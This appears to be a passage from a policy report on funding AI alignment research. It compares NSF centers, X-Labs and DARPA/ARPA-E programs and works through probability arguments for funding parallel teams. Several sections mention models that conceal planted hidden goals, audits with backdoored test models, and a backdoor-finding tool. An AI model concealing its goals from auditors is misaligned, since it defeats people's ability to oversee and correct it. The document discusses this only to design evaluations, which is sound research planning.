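NSF has favored counts of the ERCs' outputs as evidence of their value. By 2015 the centers had disclosed more than 2,200 inventions, received 739 patents, signed 1,339 licenses and created 193 companies, or about 11 patents and three companies per center. They had also trained more than 12,000 engineering graduates. The National Academies committee warned that such outputs may or may not indicate a real effect on society.

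In 2008, evaluators at the research institute SRI International estimated the economic impact of five centers over their ten years of funding. The estimates for the surrounding state or region ranged from $87 million to $356 million per center. The national estimates ranged from $3 million, which is about what NSF pays for one center for one year, to $175 million. They may be lower partly because money that a center attracts from other states is a gain for its own state but not for the country.

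SRI's evaluators cautioned that they had probably underestimated the benefits, because it is hard to put a price on a trained student, a new model or an algorithm, and many benefits arrive after the ten years are over. This matters for comparing techniques with problems, because a foundational tool that researchers worldwide use for free might add almost nothing to the estimate, while a product that one local company sells would add a lot. A government that judged alignment centers this way would favor the results that are easiest to sell over work such as a proof about debate training, which very few people will pay for.

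In one survey of companies that had joined ERCs, the main reason for joining was to follow developments in a field related to the company's business. Companies also valued access to ideas and the chance to spot future employees. Most did not get a new product or process from the center, and had not expected to. Yet evaluators found that the first generation of ERCs had affected the competitiveness of 67% of member companies. The two findings are compatible if companies benefited mainly from people and knowledge, as one would hope from a center doing foundational work. Both findings also depend on companies' own opinions of centers they had paid to join.

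None of these figures compares a center with what the same professors would have done with the same money in ordinary grants, and groups strong enough to win an ERC would probably have done well anyway. The figures also don't separate ERCs with narrow technological remits from those named for a practical use. SRI's five centers included both kinds, but with so few centers and figures ranging from $3 million to $175 million, one unusually successful company could reverse any ranking.

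All the centers that responded to the 2010 survey said the benefits had been worth the effort, though many complained about reporting requirements and bureaucracy. But the survey covered only centers that had completed their full term, and any that NSF had closed after five years might have answered differently.

### The recommendation to choose larger problems

The 2017 report recommended that NSF stop organizing centers around promising new technology areas and have them address "grand-challenge-like problems whose solutions offer the greatest benefits for society", such as clean water and personalized learning. This is close to the choice between organizing by technique and organizing by problem. The new centers would be fewer, larger and more prestigious, would have less paperwork, and would use management methods from companies and from research on teams.

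The committee reached this view without comparing ERCs organized around technologies with ERCs organized around problems, so it is not a verdict on 30 years of technique centers. The committee's task did not require that comparison. NSF had asked for a vision of the future and said explicitly that the intent was not to evaluate the ERCs. The committee gathered information through four meetings, phone calls with experts, a one-day symposium and two commissioned papers.

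Some parts of the recommendation did have evidence behind them. The complaints about paperwork came from the survey of former centers. Inflation since the mid-1980s had cut the real value of an ERC's funding by almost two-thirds, so $4 million a year bought roughly what $1.4 million would have at the start. The committee also cited research showing that engineering programs appeal more to women and underrepresented minorities when they emphasize benefits to society over technology for its own sake. This supports naming a center after a problem, since centers need good students, but it is evidence about recruitment rather than about what the students go on to discover.

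The committee's central claim, that large problems are a better focus than technology areas, was a judgment. It argued that separate fields were converging, that society's most complex problems need many kinds of expert at once, and that a shared problem would bring those experts together. This is plausible, and robotic devices that help disabled people walk are a good example. But technologies such as microscopes and machine learning have also brought fields together, without anyone having to agree on a single problem.

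The committee's paper on centers abroad gives another reason for caution. It is based mainly on program documents, with some interviews of agency officials and center directors. Several of the experts interviewed thought that centers which add significant value through truly integrated research are extremely rare. If they are right, a program that depends on deep integration among even more disciplines needs something few centers anywhere have managed.

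The details of the committee's proposal do not fully match its slogan. In one passage the committee defines the new focus as a "societal or technological need", which would include many existing ERCs. It also expected the new centers to create platforms and tools for others to build on, so it wanted foundational progress as well as solutions. It did not explain how a center rushing to provide clean water would set aside time to make its tools usable by others, whereas the three-plane chart at least requires a plan for that.

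The committee's management advice involves the most obvious personal stake, because one method it recommended, the "Five Disciplines of Innovation", comes from a book co-written by a committee member, Curtis Carlson. Expert committees usually include people who believe in their own methods, and this doesn't make the advice bad, but readers should treat it as an expert's opinion.

Following the whole recommendation would not have tested the central claim either. Suppose NSF had replaced 15 technology centers with five problem centers, each with four times the money, half the paperwork and a famous director. If the new centers had done better, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from organizing them around problems. To find out, NSF would have had to organize some of the new centers around technologies and otherwise treat them the same as the rest.

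For alignment centers, the size of the problem may matter as much as the choice to organize around one. "Make advanced AI safe" is a grand challenge in the committee's sense, but no reviewer could say in year three whether a center with that goal was failing. "Detect goals that models actively conceal" is a much smaller problem, and a reviewer could test a center's progress on it using models with planted goals, as in AuditBench.

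### Projects that span several universities

The committee expected the leaders of its new centers to coordinate people across disciplines and locations, which turn out to be separate difficulties. Cummings and Kiesler studied 62 collaborations that an NSF program had supported in 1998 and 1999. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* reports that projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others, but those whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing the researchers together in person helped only slightly.

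In a larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) examined how researchers coordinated their work in 491 NSF-funded collaborations. Projects produced more new knowledge and tools and trained more students when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared what they knew. Projects that spanned more universities did less of this and achieved less, and the lack of coordination statistically explained their poorer results.

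Some obstacles are mundane. One researcher told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers kept equipment from going to a partner university that needed it for their joint project. Universities may also have different teaching calendars and intellectual property procedures. The number of such mismatches grows quickly as more universities join, because two universities form one pair, while an ERC with a lead university and four partners has ten.

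The number of disciplines did no measurable harm in these projects, which favors problem centers, since the usual worry about them is that specialists from different fields won't understand each other. Projects with more universities did worse. A government that wants a center for hidden goals would therefore do well to find one university, or one building, that has most of the necessary specialists, even if some are slightly less distinguished than the best in the country. AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university instead pushes applicants to spread their teams across universities.

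Dividing responsibility clearly can also lead a problem-based project to organize its work by technique. The Human Genome Project had an unusually well-defined problem, which was to read all of human DNA. John Sulston, who directed one of its main centers, in Britain, recalled that "at first everyone did everything". The center soon found it faster and more accurate to hire people with different skills, from sequencing to computer analysis, and divide the work accordingly.

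The smaller of the two studies relied on researchers' own reports of outcomes, and neither randomly assigned projects to one university or several. Researchers may look for partners at other universities because a project is unusually hard, and such a project would have had fewer successes anyway. This explanation is less likely given that coordination accounted for the loss, but people may also coordinate better when a project is already going well.

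*Multi-university research teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) appears to contradict these findings. It examined 4.2 million papers from three decades and found that collaborations between universities produced the highest-impact papers, provided that the team included a top-tier university. But the data include only projects that led to published papers. Both findings can be right if long-distance collaborations fail more often but do better when they succeed. The need for a top-tier university also suggests that some of the advantage comes from who takes part.

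The ERC program's first two generations allow a rough comparison of single-university and multi-university centers. The first generation, from 1985 to 1990, consisted mostly of centers at single universities. In the second, which began in the mid-1990s, each lead university had to work with partners, including one that served minority students. The later centers appeared to be more productive, and evaluators found that they had improved the competitiveness of 75% of member companies, compared with 67% for the first generation. These results don't necessarily contradict Cummings and Kiesler, because NSF had also introduced the three-plane chart, given new centers more help in starting up, and learned from a decade of mistakes. The centers may have improved for these reasons even if working with partners slowed them down. The partnerships were also meant to diversify engineering, and the ERCs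 did attract higher proportions of women and minority students than other engineering programs.

### X-Labs

In May 2026, NSF announced its X-Labs program, with $1.5 billion over ten years for independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs. An X-Lab is supposed to be a separate organization, whereas an ERC sits inside a university and shares its professors with their departments.

Under NSF's original solicitation, an independent lab must control its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without asking a parent institution, and should make decisions in "days not weeks". Its leaders must normally work there full time. Taking departments out of the matrix avoids the problem of who decides on tenure, but it also leaves researchers without nearby colleagues in their specialty, unless the lab is large enough to employ several of each kind of specialist.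 According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, NSF has since softened its "autonomy factor test" into an "assessment" without strict pass marks.

| | Engineering Research Centers | X-Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Usually the applicants | NSF sets the topic, and applicants set a mission within it |
| Home | A lead university with partners | An independent organization |
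| Staff | Professors who also belong to departments | Mostly full-time employees |
| Largest annual award | About $5 million | $50 million after the preparatory phase |
| Main decisions on continuing | Reviews in years 3 and 6 | A review after 9 to 12 months, and another 2 to 3 years later |
| How money arrives | Yearly, subject to progress | After NSF accepts each milestone |

The program starts with a preparatory phase, in which a team receives up to $1.5 million to work out its plans, its governance, and small, medium and large versions of its budget. The three budgets are meant to show NSF what it would lose by paying less, and any funder could copy the idea. NSF then picks teams for the first full phase. A three-year award at the maximum rate would cost $150 million, so ten of them would use up the whole $1.5 billion. This resembles the small number of large bets that the 2017 committee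 wanted.

NSF has announced five topics for its most ambitious new program for research organizations. Four name technologies: scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, components for quantum systems, AI for physical systems, and computing at the limits of physics. The fifth, "From Sequence to Function", sounds more like a scientific question. None is a grand challenge like clean water. Nine years after the committee advised NSF to turn from technology areas to society's problems, the program has largely returned to technologies, though with far more money and independence than an ERC ever had.

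Each X-Lab team proposes a mission, which moves the lab partway toward being a problem center. NSF defines a mission as a new platform technology and the research problems it would help solve, and it will not fund a team that wants to advance several branches of a technology without a clear goal. An X-Lab can change its technical approach without permission and can ask NSF to renegotiate its milestones. On the grid, it occupies a few cells in one row, chosen by the team. But like a technique center, it would lose much of its purpose if another group solved the same problem with an unrelated method.

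In December 2026 NSF named the first seven teams that it intends to fund for the preparatory phase, all of them working on scientific instruments. One team, Theia Labs, is building an instrument to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. The instrument could serve many areas of biology, so Theia resembles a technique center, with a single demanding task as its test. Another team, at MIT, must show that it can manage its own operations before it moves to the next phase.

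No X-Labs topic so far concerns alignment, but in September NSF asked for suggestions for new ones. An interpretability lab would suit the program, which favors tools that open up whole fields. Its founders would have to choose one difficult task for the tools and persuade NSF that AI companies were not already funding the work, because the program excludes technologies that have attracted substantial private investment. They would also have to divide the research into milestones. Since the team would be paid only for the milestones it met, it would be much safer promising a faster probe by a certain date than an explanation of why probes sometimes fail.

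## DARPA programs and temporary ownership of a problem

An X-Lab or an Engineering Research Center needs enough work for its staff for as long as it exists, but most DARPA programs have no center. One official takes charge of a problem for a few years, pays researchers at universities and companies to try to solve it, and then leaves. The researchers stay in their own departments and laboratories, so they can work on the problem while keeping up with their specialty.

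### From an idea to a closed program

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how this works at DARPA and at ARPA-E, a smaller agency that the US Department of Energy runs on the same model. In 2018 DARPA had about $3 billion for outside research and roughly 100 program managers, or about $30 million per manager. It recruits them from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years.

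A new manager at ARPA-E may spend 18 months of a three-year term designing a program. The manager talks to researchers and companies, holds workshops, looks for a need that other funders have missed, and pitches the program to the agency's leaders. Programs often have a numerical target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E started a program on storing electricity for the grid and accepted only proposals that projected a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Applicants could propose any new kind of battery or other storage that might meet that target. The energy industry later adopted the same figure as its benchmark.

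The manager then chooses the teams. A typical ARPA-E program might give ten teams $3 million each, often for competing technologies. DARPA managers can choose teams without outside reviewers, and they put teams together by introducing people who would not otherwise have met. Researchers at MIT were more likely to work with new collaborators when DARPA funded them than when other agencies did. The teams report every quarter, and the manager can change their milestones, give them more money or end their projects. The projects usually last about three years, and the program closes when they finish.

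A DARPA program manager is responsible for one problem and recruits teams using whichever techniques look promising. An interpretability group could join a three-year program on hidden goals and then return to its own questions without changing its remit. The arrangement is weaker at preserving knowledge of the problem. Each team understands its own method, but the manager, who eventually leaves, may be the only person who has followed all of them closely.

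Azoulay and colleagues think the parts of the model depend on each other. A manager who picks risky proposals needs the power to redirect them, and talented people may not take the job without both powers. If so, a program like AI Forge, which has fixed end dates but leaves selection to a council, may get less from the model than DARPA does. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

A government that wants to copy DARPA has to decide which version to copy, because the agency has not always worked the same way. In the 1960s and 1990s, its managers tended to back good people in broad areas. Directors George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether in the 2000s relied more on milestones that a project had to meet to continue. Under Tether, the share of money going to academic researchers fell by half, although DARPA's total funding stayed about the same.

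### How ARPA-E's managers used their freedom

Outsiders have rarely been able to check what DARPA's managers do, but ARPA-E gave evaluators anonymized data on its applications and projects. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2017 assessment, covers the agency's first six years. About 5% of the ideas researchers submitted led to an award. Outside reviewers scored the full applications, but the winners averaged only 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the losers. If ARPA-E had funded the highest-scoring applications until the money ran out, 49% of its projects would not have been funded. Among proposals with the same average score, managers were more likely to choose those on which the reviewers disagreed.

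The managers also changed projects often. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and this is probably an undercount because the database did not reliably record edits to existing milestones. The average project received about $0.2 million on top of its initial award of $2.3 million and ran half a year longer than planned.

Managers ended projects much less often, stopping 25 of 440 early, or about 6%. Elsewhere, the assessment lists only 234 completed projects, and if all 25 were among those, the rate would be 11%. Either way, most projects ended because their time was up. The quarterly ratings suggest managers were patient. A project that had missed major milestones got a "red" rating, and 66% of red projects were still red the following quarter. Some that stayed red for several quarters later recovered and ran to the end.

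Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that managers reacted more to poor performance than to good performance. Projects that had their time or money cut were less likely to produce short-term results than uncut projects of similar final size. This suggests that managers mostly cut the weaker projects, although cuts can also disrupt work that would have gone well.

Because designing a program takes up to half of a manager's term, managers often leave before their projects finish. About 70% of projects changed manager at least once, but the assessment found no sign that this harmed them. Projects that changed manager were also more likely to lead to a patent application. Contractors with technical expertise help with the handover. A problem can apparently pass from one temporary owner to another without much damage, at least when the milestones are already written down.

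This evidence shows more about how the managers behaved than about whether they chose well. ARPA-E judged a project partly by its milestones, which the manager could change, so a project could finish with a good rating because its manager had made the targets easier. The evaluators found no evidence that projects with lower reviewer rankings performed worse, but too few projects had finished for a regression analysis. Ambrose (2017) reported that the National Academies committee praised ARPA-E's practices but thought it was too early to see transformative effects. The evidence also comes from a small group of people, since Azoulay and Fuchs sat on that committee and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants.

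### Whether alignment suits the model

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the model for research that has a clear mission, involves an early-stage technology, and takes place in a system that is bad at putting new ideas to use. Alignment research only partly meets each condition.

It has a mission, but Azoulay and colleagues also want goals that a manager can measure and divide into smaller ones. They doubt that the BRAIN Initiative, an American program to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, would fit the DARPA model, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. The goal "understand how neural networks work" has the same problem. A manager could measure progress toward "find planted goals in 90% of test models, with false alarms in no more than 5% of clean ones," and teams from all four rows of the grid could compete on it. A DARPA program on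 detecting hidden goals would therefore be much easier to run than one on the foundations of interpretability.

The condition about early-stage technology relies on an S-shaped curve. As researchers work on a new technology, its performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. The DARPA model works best near the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it. Debate training and most interpretability tools seem to be at that stage. Ordinary adversarial training is further along, and companies have their own reasons to improve it. But placing a technology on the curve requires agreement on what counts as performance. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders, for example, improved in accuracy but barely in practical usefulness.

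An early technology can also need basic science that has no application yet. Azoulay and colleagues say DARPA-style programs do such science only when a project requires it. For basic science itself, they point to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports biologists for long periods and lets them change direction. An earlier study by Azoulay and others found that these biologists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whom the National Institutes of Health funded for specific aims. The comparison is from biology, but it supports giving some interpretability researchers long grants instead of putting them all through three-year programs.

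The remaining condition concerns what happens to a good idea after someone has it. Azoulay and colleagues contrast energy, where a new technology may need huge amounts of capital and must compete with established suppliers from the start, with drug development, where larger companies routinely buy promising drugs from small ones. Alignment resembles both. AI companies have a strong incentive to adopt a method that makes their models more reliable for customers. They have less incentive to adopt one that slows training but prevents a rare disaster, since most of the benefit would go to people outside the company. A public program would add the most by developing this second kind of method, but it would also have the most trouble getting anyone to use it. DARPA can at least hope that the military will buy what it develops, whereas an alignment agency would have to persuade a few companies to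 adopt its methods or work with a regulator that could require them to.

### Speech Understanding Research

DARPA, then called ARPA, started its Speech Understanding Research program in 1971, when almost nobody had experience with computers that could follow connected speech. A study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell set the targets in advance. Within five years, a system had to accept connected speech from many speakers, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a grammar suited to one task, and about 300 million instructions per second of speech. It had to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

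These targets did not specify a method. Newell's group recommended combining six kinds of knowledge, from the sound to the meaning of the sentence, and the contractors did this in different ways. Carnegie Mellon University, the company BBN, and the System Development Corporation working with the Stanford Research Institute built systems, while other groups studied subjects such as phonetics. Carnegie Mellon's two main systems were Hearsay-II and Harpy. Hearsay-II kept each kind of knowledge in a separate program and combined the programs' hypotheses in a shared data structure called a "blackboard". Harpy combined everything into one network of all the sentences its grammar allowed, then searched for the path that best matched the sound. According to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, Harpy met the program's main goal in 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

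People disagreed about how much Harpy had achieved, because the targets fixed the size of the vocabulary but not how restrictive the grammar could be. Suppose that two systems each have a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but one's grammar allows 10 possible words at each point in a sentence and the other's allows 100. The first has to distinguish 100,000 five-word sentences, and the second 10 billion. Harpy used a tightly restricted language, which met the targets as written. Rivals that attempted looser grammars could fairly say that their lower scores came from a harder task, and the targets gave no way to adjust for the difference.

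A program on hidden goals could easily repeat this mistake. A target of finding 90% of them means little unless the program also specifies how well the test models conceal them. Some test models are easier to audit than others, as in AuditBench, so a team that could choose its own could meet almost any target.

ARPA let the program end without a successor. Some of its ideas lasted, including the blackboard, which developers of other AI software adopted, and Harpy's search through a single large network. But a manager who funds rival techniques can still miss the right one. The statistical approach that later dominated speech recognition came largely from IBM, which was not one of the program's main contractors. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* traces it to work that Lalit Bahl, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer published in 1983.

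### Scoring everyone on the same data

When DARPA returned to speech in the 1980s, it changed how groups compared their systems. They trained on the same recordings, and the government standards bureau that is now NIST tested them on other recordings they had not heard. The usual score was

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

If a system gets one word wrong and leaves out another in a 20-word sentence, its error rate is 2/20, or 10%. DARPA also supported similar evaluations for written language. In the Message Understanding Conferences, for instance, systems filled in forms about events described in the same set of reports, and evaluators compared these with forms filled in by people.

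Common data removed the ambiguity that had surrounded Harpy, because every system was now tested on the same sentences. Keeping the test recordings secret made it harder to tune a system to the test. A research group could also find out within months whether an idea worked, without persuading a program manager that it was promising. A small group could try a new component without first collecting thousands of its own recordings.

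This is an appealing compromise for a funder choosing between organizing by technique and organizing by problem. Specialists stay in their own groups and work on the methods they know, while the test compares those methods on one problem. The arrangement requires a permanent evaluator more than a permanent problem center. A standards agency could keep a set of test models with planted goals, replace them as models improve, and let any technique center submit its tools.

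Speech recognition and natural language both met or exceeded the ambitious goals that DARPA had set in 1983, while computer vision and expert systems fell short. That is suggestive, but speech may have been ready for progress, and computers were also getting faster. The new score also required less than the old one. The goal of the 1971 program was to build machines that understood a request, and a system can transcribe every word of a request correctly without knowing what it means.

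### Strategic Computing

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a much more ambitious program. It was supposed to advance computer chips, computer architecture and AI software together, and then combine them into machines that could see, hear, speak and think. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the program's history in *Strategic Computing*, a book that DARPA commissioned and later stopped paying for.

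The program began with two plans. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology and follow whatever worked. He drew the program as a pyramid, with shared equipment and services at the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the military would pay only for products, so he added three with timetables: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots, and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper with realizing that research is uncertain, but also that DARPA needed this kind of pitch to get a larger computing budget. In effect, Kahn wanted to organize the work by technique and Cooper by problem, and DARPA promised both in the official plan.

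The applications depended on research that might not succeed. The vehicle needed computer vision that could turn millions of data points into a consistent picture of the road, and nobody managed to build it. Several applications needed expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. Researchers had made progress on the parts of such systems but could not combine them into one general-purpose program. If an application needs five new components and each has an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

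DARPA's managers never agreed on who should fit the parts together. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, wanted one contractor to collect the components and install them in the applications, but he left before the plan was ready. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, regrouped the projects under new headings, which broke some of the links between them. His successor, Jack Schwartz, preferred to back the techniques that were advancing fastest and withdrew support from those that lagged. This was sensible for a portfolio of techniques, but some of the components he dropped were ones the applications required.

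The short terms that bring new ideas into DARPA made this worse. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had hired to carry out the plan, all left within months of each other in 1985. Changes of manager seem to have done no harm at ARPA-E, where projects were separate and lasted about three years. But Strategic Computing needed dozens of projects to fit together over a decade, and each new manager had a different idea of how they would do so.

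Roland and Shiman conclude that managers can coordinate a complex system when its parts already exist or are within reach, as they were for the Apollo spacecraft, but cannot plan connections between parts that nobody has invented. They recommend that early research aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave integration to others. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, puts more weight on timing and suggests that many goals may have been out of reach in the 1980s under any management. Both explanations are a warning for AISI's Alignment Team, whose safety case also needs every part to work.

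The program left behind a good deal. Its speech recognition work attracted commercial partners, the navy got two planning systems it could use, and Carnegie Mellon kept developing its self-driving vehicles. Roland and Shiman report, only as hearsay, that a logistics program called DART repaid all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI through its use in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA's support also helped show that computers with thousands of processors could do practical work, but Thinking Machines, the best-known company to build them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

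The program's biggest success at building up research was probably MOSIS, a service that manufactured chips that researchers had designed. Kahn had started it before Strategic Computing began. It solved no particular military problem, had no natural end date, and could not survive as a business, so DARPA quietly kept paying for it even though it did not fit the agency's usual model. Alignment research may need something similar, such as shared computing or a well-maintained set of interpretability tools. A manager with a three-year term has little reason to start such a project and cannot promise that it will continue.

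### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is the closest of these cases to modern interpretability research. It took its name from a family of techniques. DARPA wanted AI systems that could explain their decisions to users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's alerts to investigate. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes three approaches: changing neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, using models with a simpler structure, and experimenting on a model from the outside to build an approximate explanation of it. Eleven teams developed techniques, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

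DARPA originally planned to test the teams on one of two common problems in the later phase, as the speech evaluations had done, but then decided it would learn more from a wider range of problems. In the final year, the evaluators scored how well each team had designed its study instead of ranking the techniques on a single task. This probably improved the studies, but it left no measure like the word error rate to show whether one approach had beaten another.

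The studies involved about 12,700 people. Turek, the program's second manager, reports in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, and they improved performance only on tasks difficult enough for people to need them. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hinder users. In one study, radiologists who saw examples of what a system had learned became better at predicting the system's answer than at diagnosing the patient's collapsed lung. That is useful for checking the system but does not in itself improve medical care.

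One team had people play part of the video game StarCraft II alongside AI helpers. Many players started with badly wrong ideas about how the AI worked. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), the team's own account, reports that explanations helped players judge when the AI would do well or badly, and that players and AI performed better together. The team found no significant improvement without explanations.

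Research outside the program has been less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes user research in which explanations did not help people significantly more than showing how confident the AI was. It also notes inconsistent results across studies for trust, understanding and performance. A program asked to "help users know when to rely on AI" would have had to consider confidence scores as a serious alternative to explanations. Explainable AI's original evaluation plan compared full explanations with partial explanations, no explanations and a conventional AI system. Those comparisons could show whether explanations helped, but not whether something simpler would have worked as well.

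Organizing the program around techniques had an advantage, because some of the techniques turned out to be useful for other problems. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool that helped people find "backdoors", which are hidden triggers that make an image classifier give the wrong answer. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. The problem came from a separate intelligence research program, and it is closer to finding hidden goals than to helping an analyst with alerts. A manager who judged the work only by how well it helped ordinary users might have missed this use.

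The program also left a public collection of software and papers, and detailed methods for testing explanations on people. Other researchers have been slow to adopt this testing, judging by MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn’t tested on humans*. After DARPA stopped paying for user studies, nobody was responsible for requiring them.

### The programs that people remember

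DARPA's supporters usually cite the internet, satellite navigation and stealth aircraft. These successes are impressive, but they do not show how many other programs DARPA tried or what would have happened without the agency. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may fail 85% of the time, but this is a guess, and nobody outside the agency has the records to check it.

A high failure rate may be acceptable, since one success on the scale of the internet could outweigh hundreds of failures, but it makes the model very hard to evaluate. If one program in 100 produces something transformative, an agency that has finished 20 programs has only an 18% chance of having had at least one such success (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A new alignment agency could therefore have nothing spectacular to show after a decade, whether it was as good as DARPA or was wasting its money.

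DARPA has also made its failures hard to study. Azoulay and colleagues believe that Roland and Shiman are the only academic researchers to have had inside access to its archives, and they did not get everything they asked for. When Strategic Computing missed its goal of machine intelligence, DARPA moved on to "high performance computing" without announcing that the original program had failed. It closed the program in June 1993 and, according to Roland and Shiman, left it off the list of achievements it presented to Congress. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review after any program of that size. An alignment funder could include such a review in a program's first budget, with money for an outside historian and a promise of access to the files, before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing.

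ARPA-E has been more open, but its record is short. A later study looked at the startups it had funded. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein argues that risky projects were no worse a use of public money, while the agency objects that the study left out companies that grew out of university research the agency had sponsored. For now, the stronger argument for the model is that its design makes sense, because someone looks for neglected problems, several techniques are tried, and the funding ends on a known date.

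### Scores for goals that are hard to measure

The speech evaluations worked because a person could write down what the speaker had said. Planted goals give an alignment program a similar way to check results, since the researchers who trained the model know which goals they planted. They do not know whether those goals resemble the ones a model might develop during ordinary training. If planted goals leave clearer traces inside a model, interpretability tools will score well on the test but miss goals that arise in ordinary training, and every team will have spent three years improving at the wrong task. A manager could reduce this risk by asking separate groups to plant goals in different ways and holding back some of the methods until the final test.

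Turek's presentation also considers decisions that have no single right answer. For example, radiologists outline the same tumor differently, so evaluators can check whether a program's outline falls within the range that experts produce instead of comparing it with one "correct" outline. Turek proposes to extend this to difficult decisions by giving a person or an AI system a set of scenarios and measuring how closely the responses match those of trusted decision-makers. This could work for an AI system that advises on ordinary medical cases. But it measures agreement with the experts, so a system that shared their mistakes would score well.

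For systems more capable than their overseers, agreement with experts could be a bad sign, since a better answer might look wrong to them. A program could still test oversight on a smaller scale by having people without medical training supervise an AI on medical questions, then asking doctors to check the results. The manager could use the scores to compare debate with other methods, and teams could improve on them every few months. But doctors could no longer provide the correct answers once the AI knew more medicine than they did, which is the situation the program would be trying to prepare for.

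## When parallel work is worth paying for

DARPA and ARPA-E managers often pay several teams to work on one problem, knowing that most will fail. A budget office can see this as paying for the same work several times. Whether it is wasteful depends on what a second team could discover that the first could not, and simple probability helps estimate the value of that.

### Replication, rival approaches and duplication

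Suppose a team reports that its new tool finds hidden goals in models. Another team could replicate the work on different models to see whether the result holds. It could also try a rival approach, such as questioning a model instead of examining its internals, in case the tool has limits. It would be duplicating the work only if it built much the same tool and ran it on the same models because it had not heard about the first one.

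Replication is less useful when both teams could make the same mistake. Suppose one in five new tools works, and a test gives a positive result for 90% of the tools that work and 10% of those that don't. After one positive result, the chance that the tool works is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. A second positive result on a fresh set of models raises it to 95%. But if the second team reuses the original models and so gets the same result whether or not the tool works, the chance stays at 69%.

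### Six teams on one problem

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a memo for the RAND Corporation, considered when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects. The case for doing so was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

The basic arithmetic is short. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

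1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.2, a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and six attempts produce at least one success 74% of the time.

Teams that use the same technique are not independent, though. If interpretability cannot detect hidden goals in current models, six interpretability teams will all fail, however good they are. Suppose each technique has a 0.4 chance of being viable, meaning it can solve the problem at all, and each team using a viable technique has a 0.5 chance of succeeding. Any one team still has a 0.2 chance of success, but the funder's overall chance now depends on how it divides the teams among techniques.

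| Placement of six teams | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All on one technique | 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁶) | 0.39 |
| Three on each of two techniques | 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.875)² | 0.58 |
| Two on each of three techniques | 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.75)³ | 0.66 |
| One on each of six techniques | 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.5)⁶ | 0.74 |
| One on each of six, if lone teams are too small | 1 − (1 − 0.4 × 0.1)⁶ | 0.22 |

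A funder that put all six teams on one technique and used the simple formula would expect a 74% chance of success but have a 39% chance. More teams on that technique would hardly help, because the chance can never exceed 40%. After the first team, a second team on the same technique adds 10 percentage points, while a team on a new technique adds 16.

The last row of the table shows the main argument against spreading teams as widely as possible. A team working alone on a technique may have too few engineers, or nobody who knows the method well enough to catch mistakes. If this cuts its chance of success on a viable technique from 0.5 to 0.1, six lone teams do worse than six teams on one technique. Lone teams beat three pairs only if each keeps a chance of at least 0.41. A funder is unlikely to know this number precisely, but it can ask applicants what they would lose by working alone.

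The techniques also have to fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai found that three alignment methods shared almost all their failure conditions. If the three techniques in the table were either all viable or all useless, two teams on each would have a 0.39 chance of success, the same as six teams on one. Spreading teams across techniques also only makes sense when the funder doesn't know which technique is best. If one technique had a 0.8 chance of being viable and five others had 0.1 each, putting all six teams on the strongest technique would give a 0.79 chance of success, against 0.54 for one team on each.

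### How many attempts to buy

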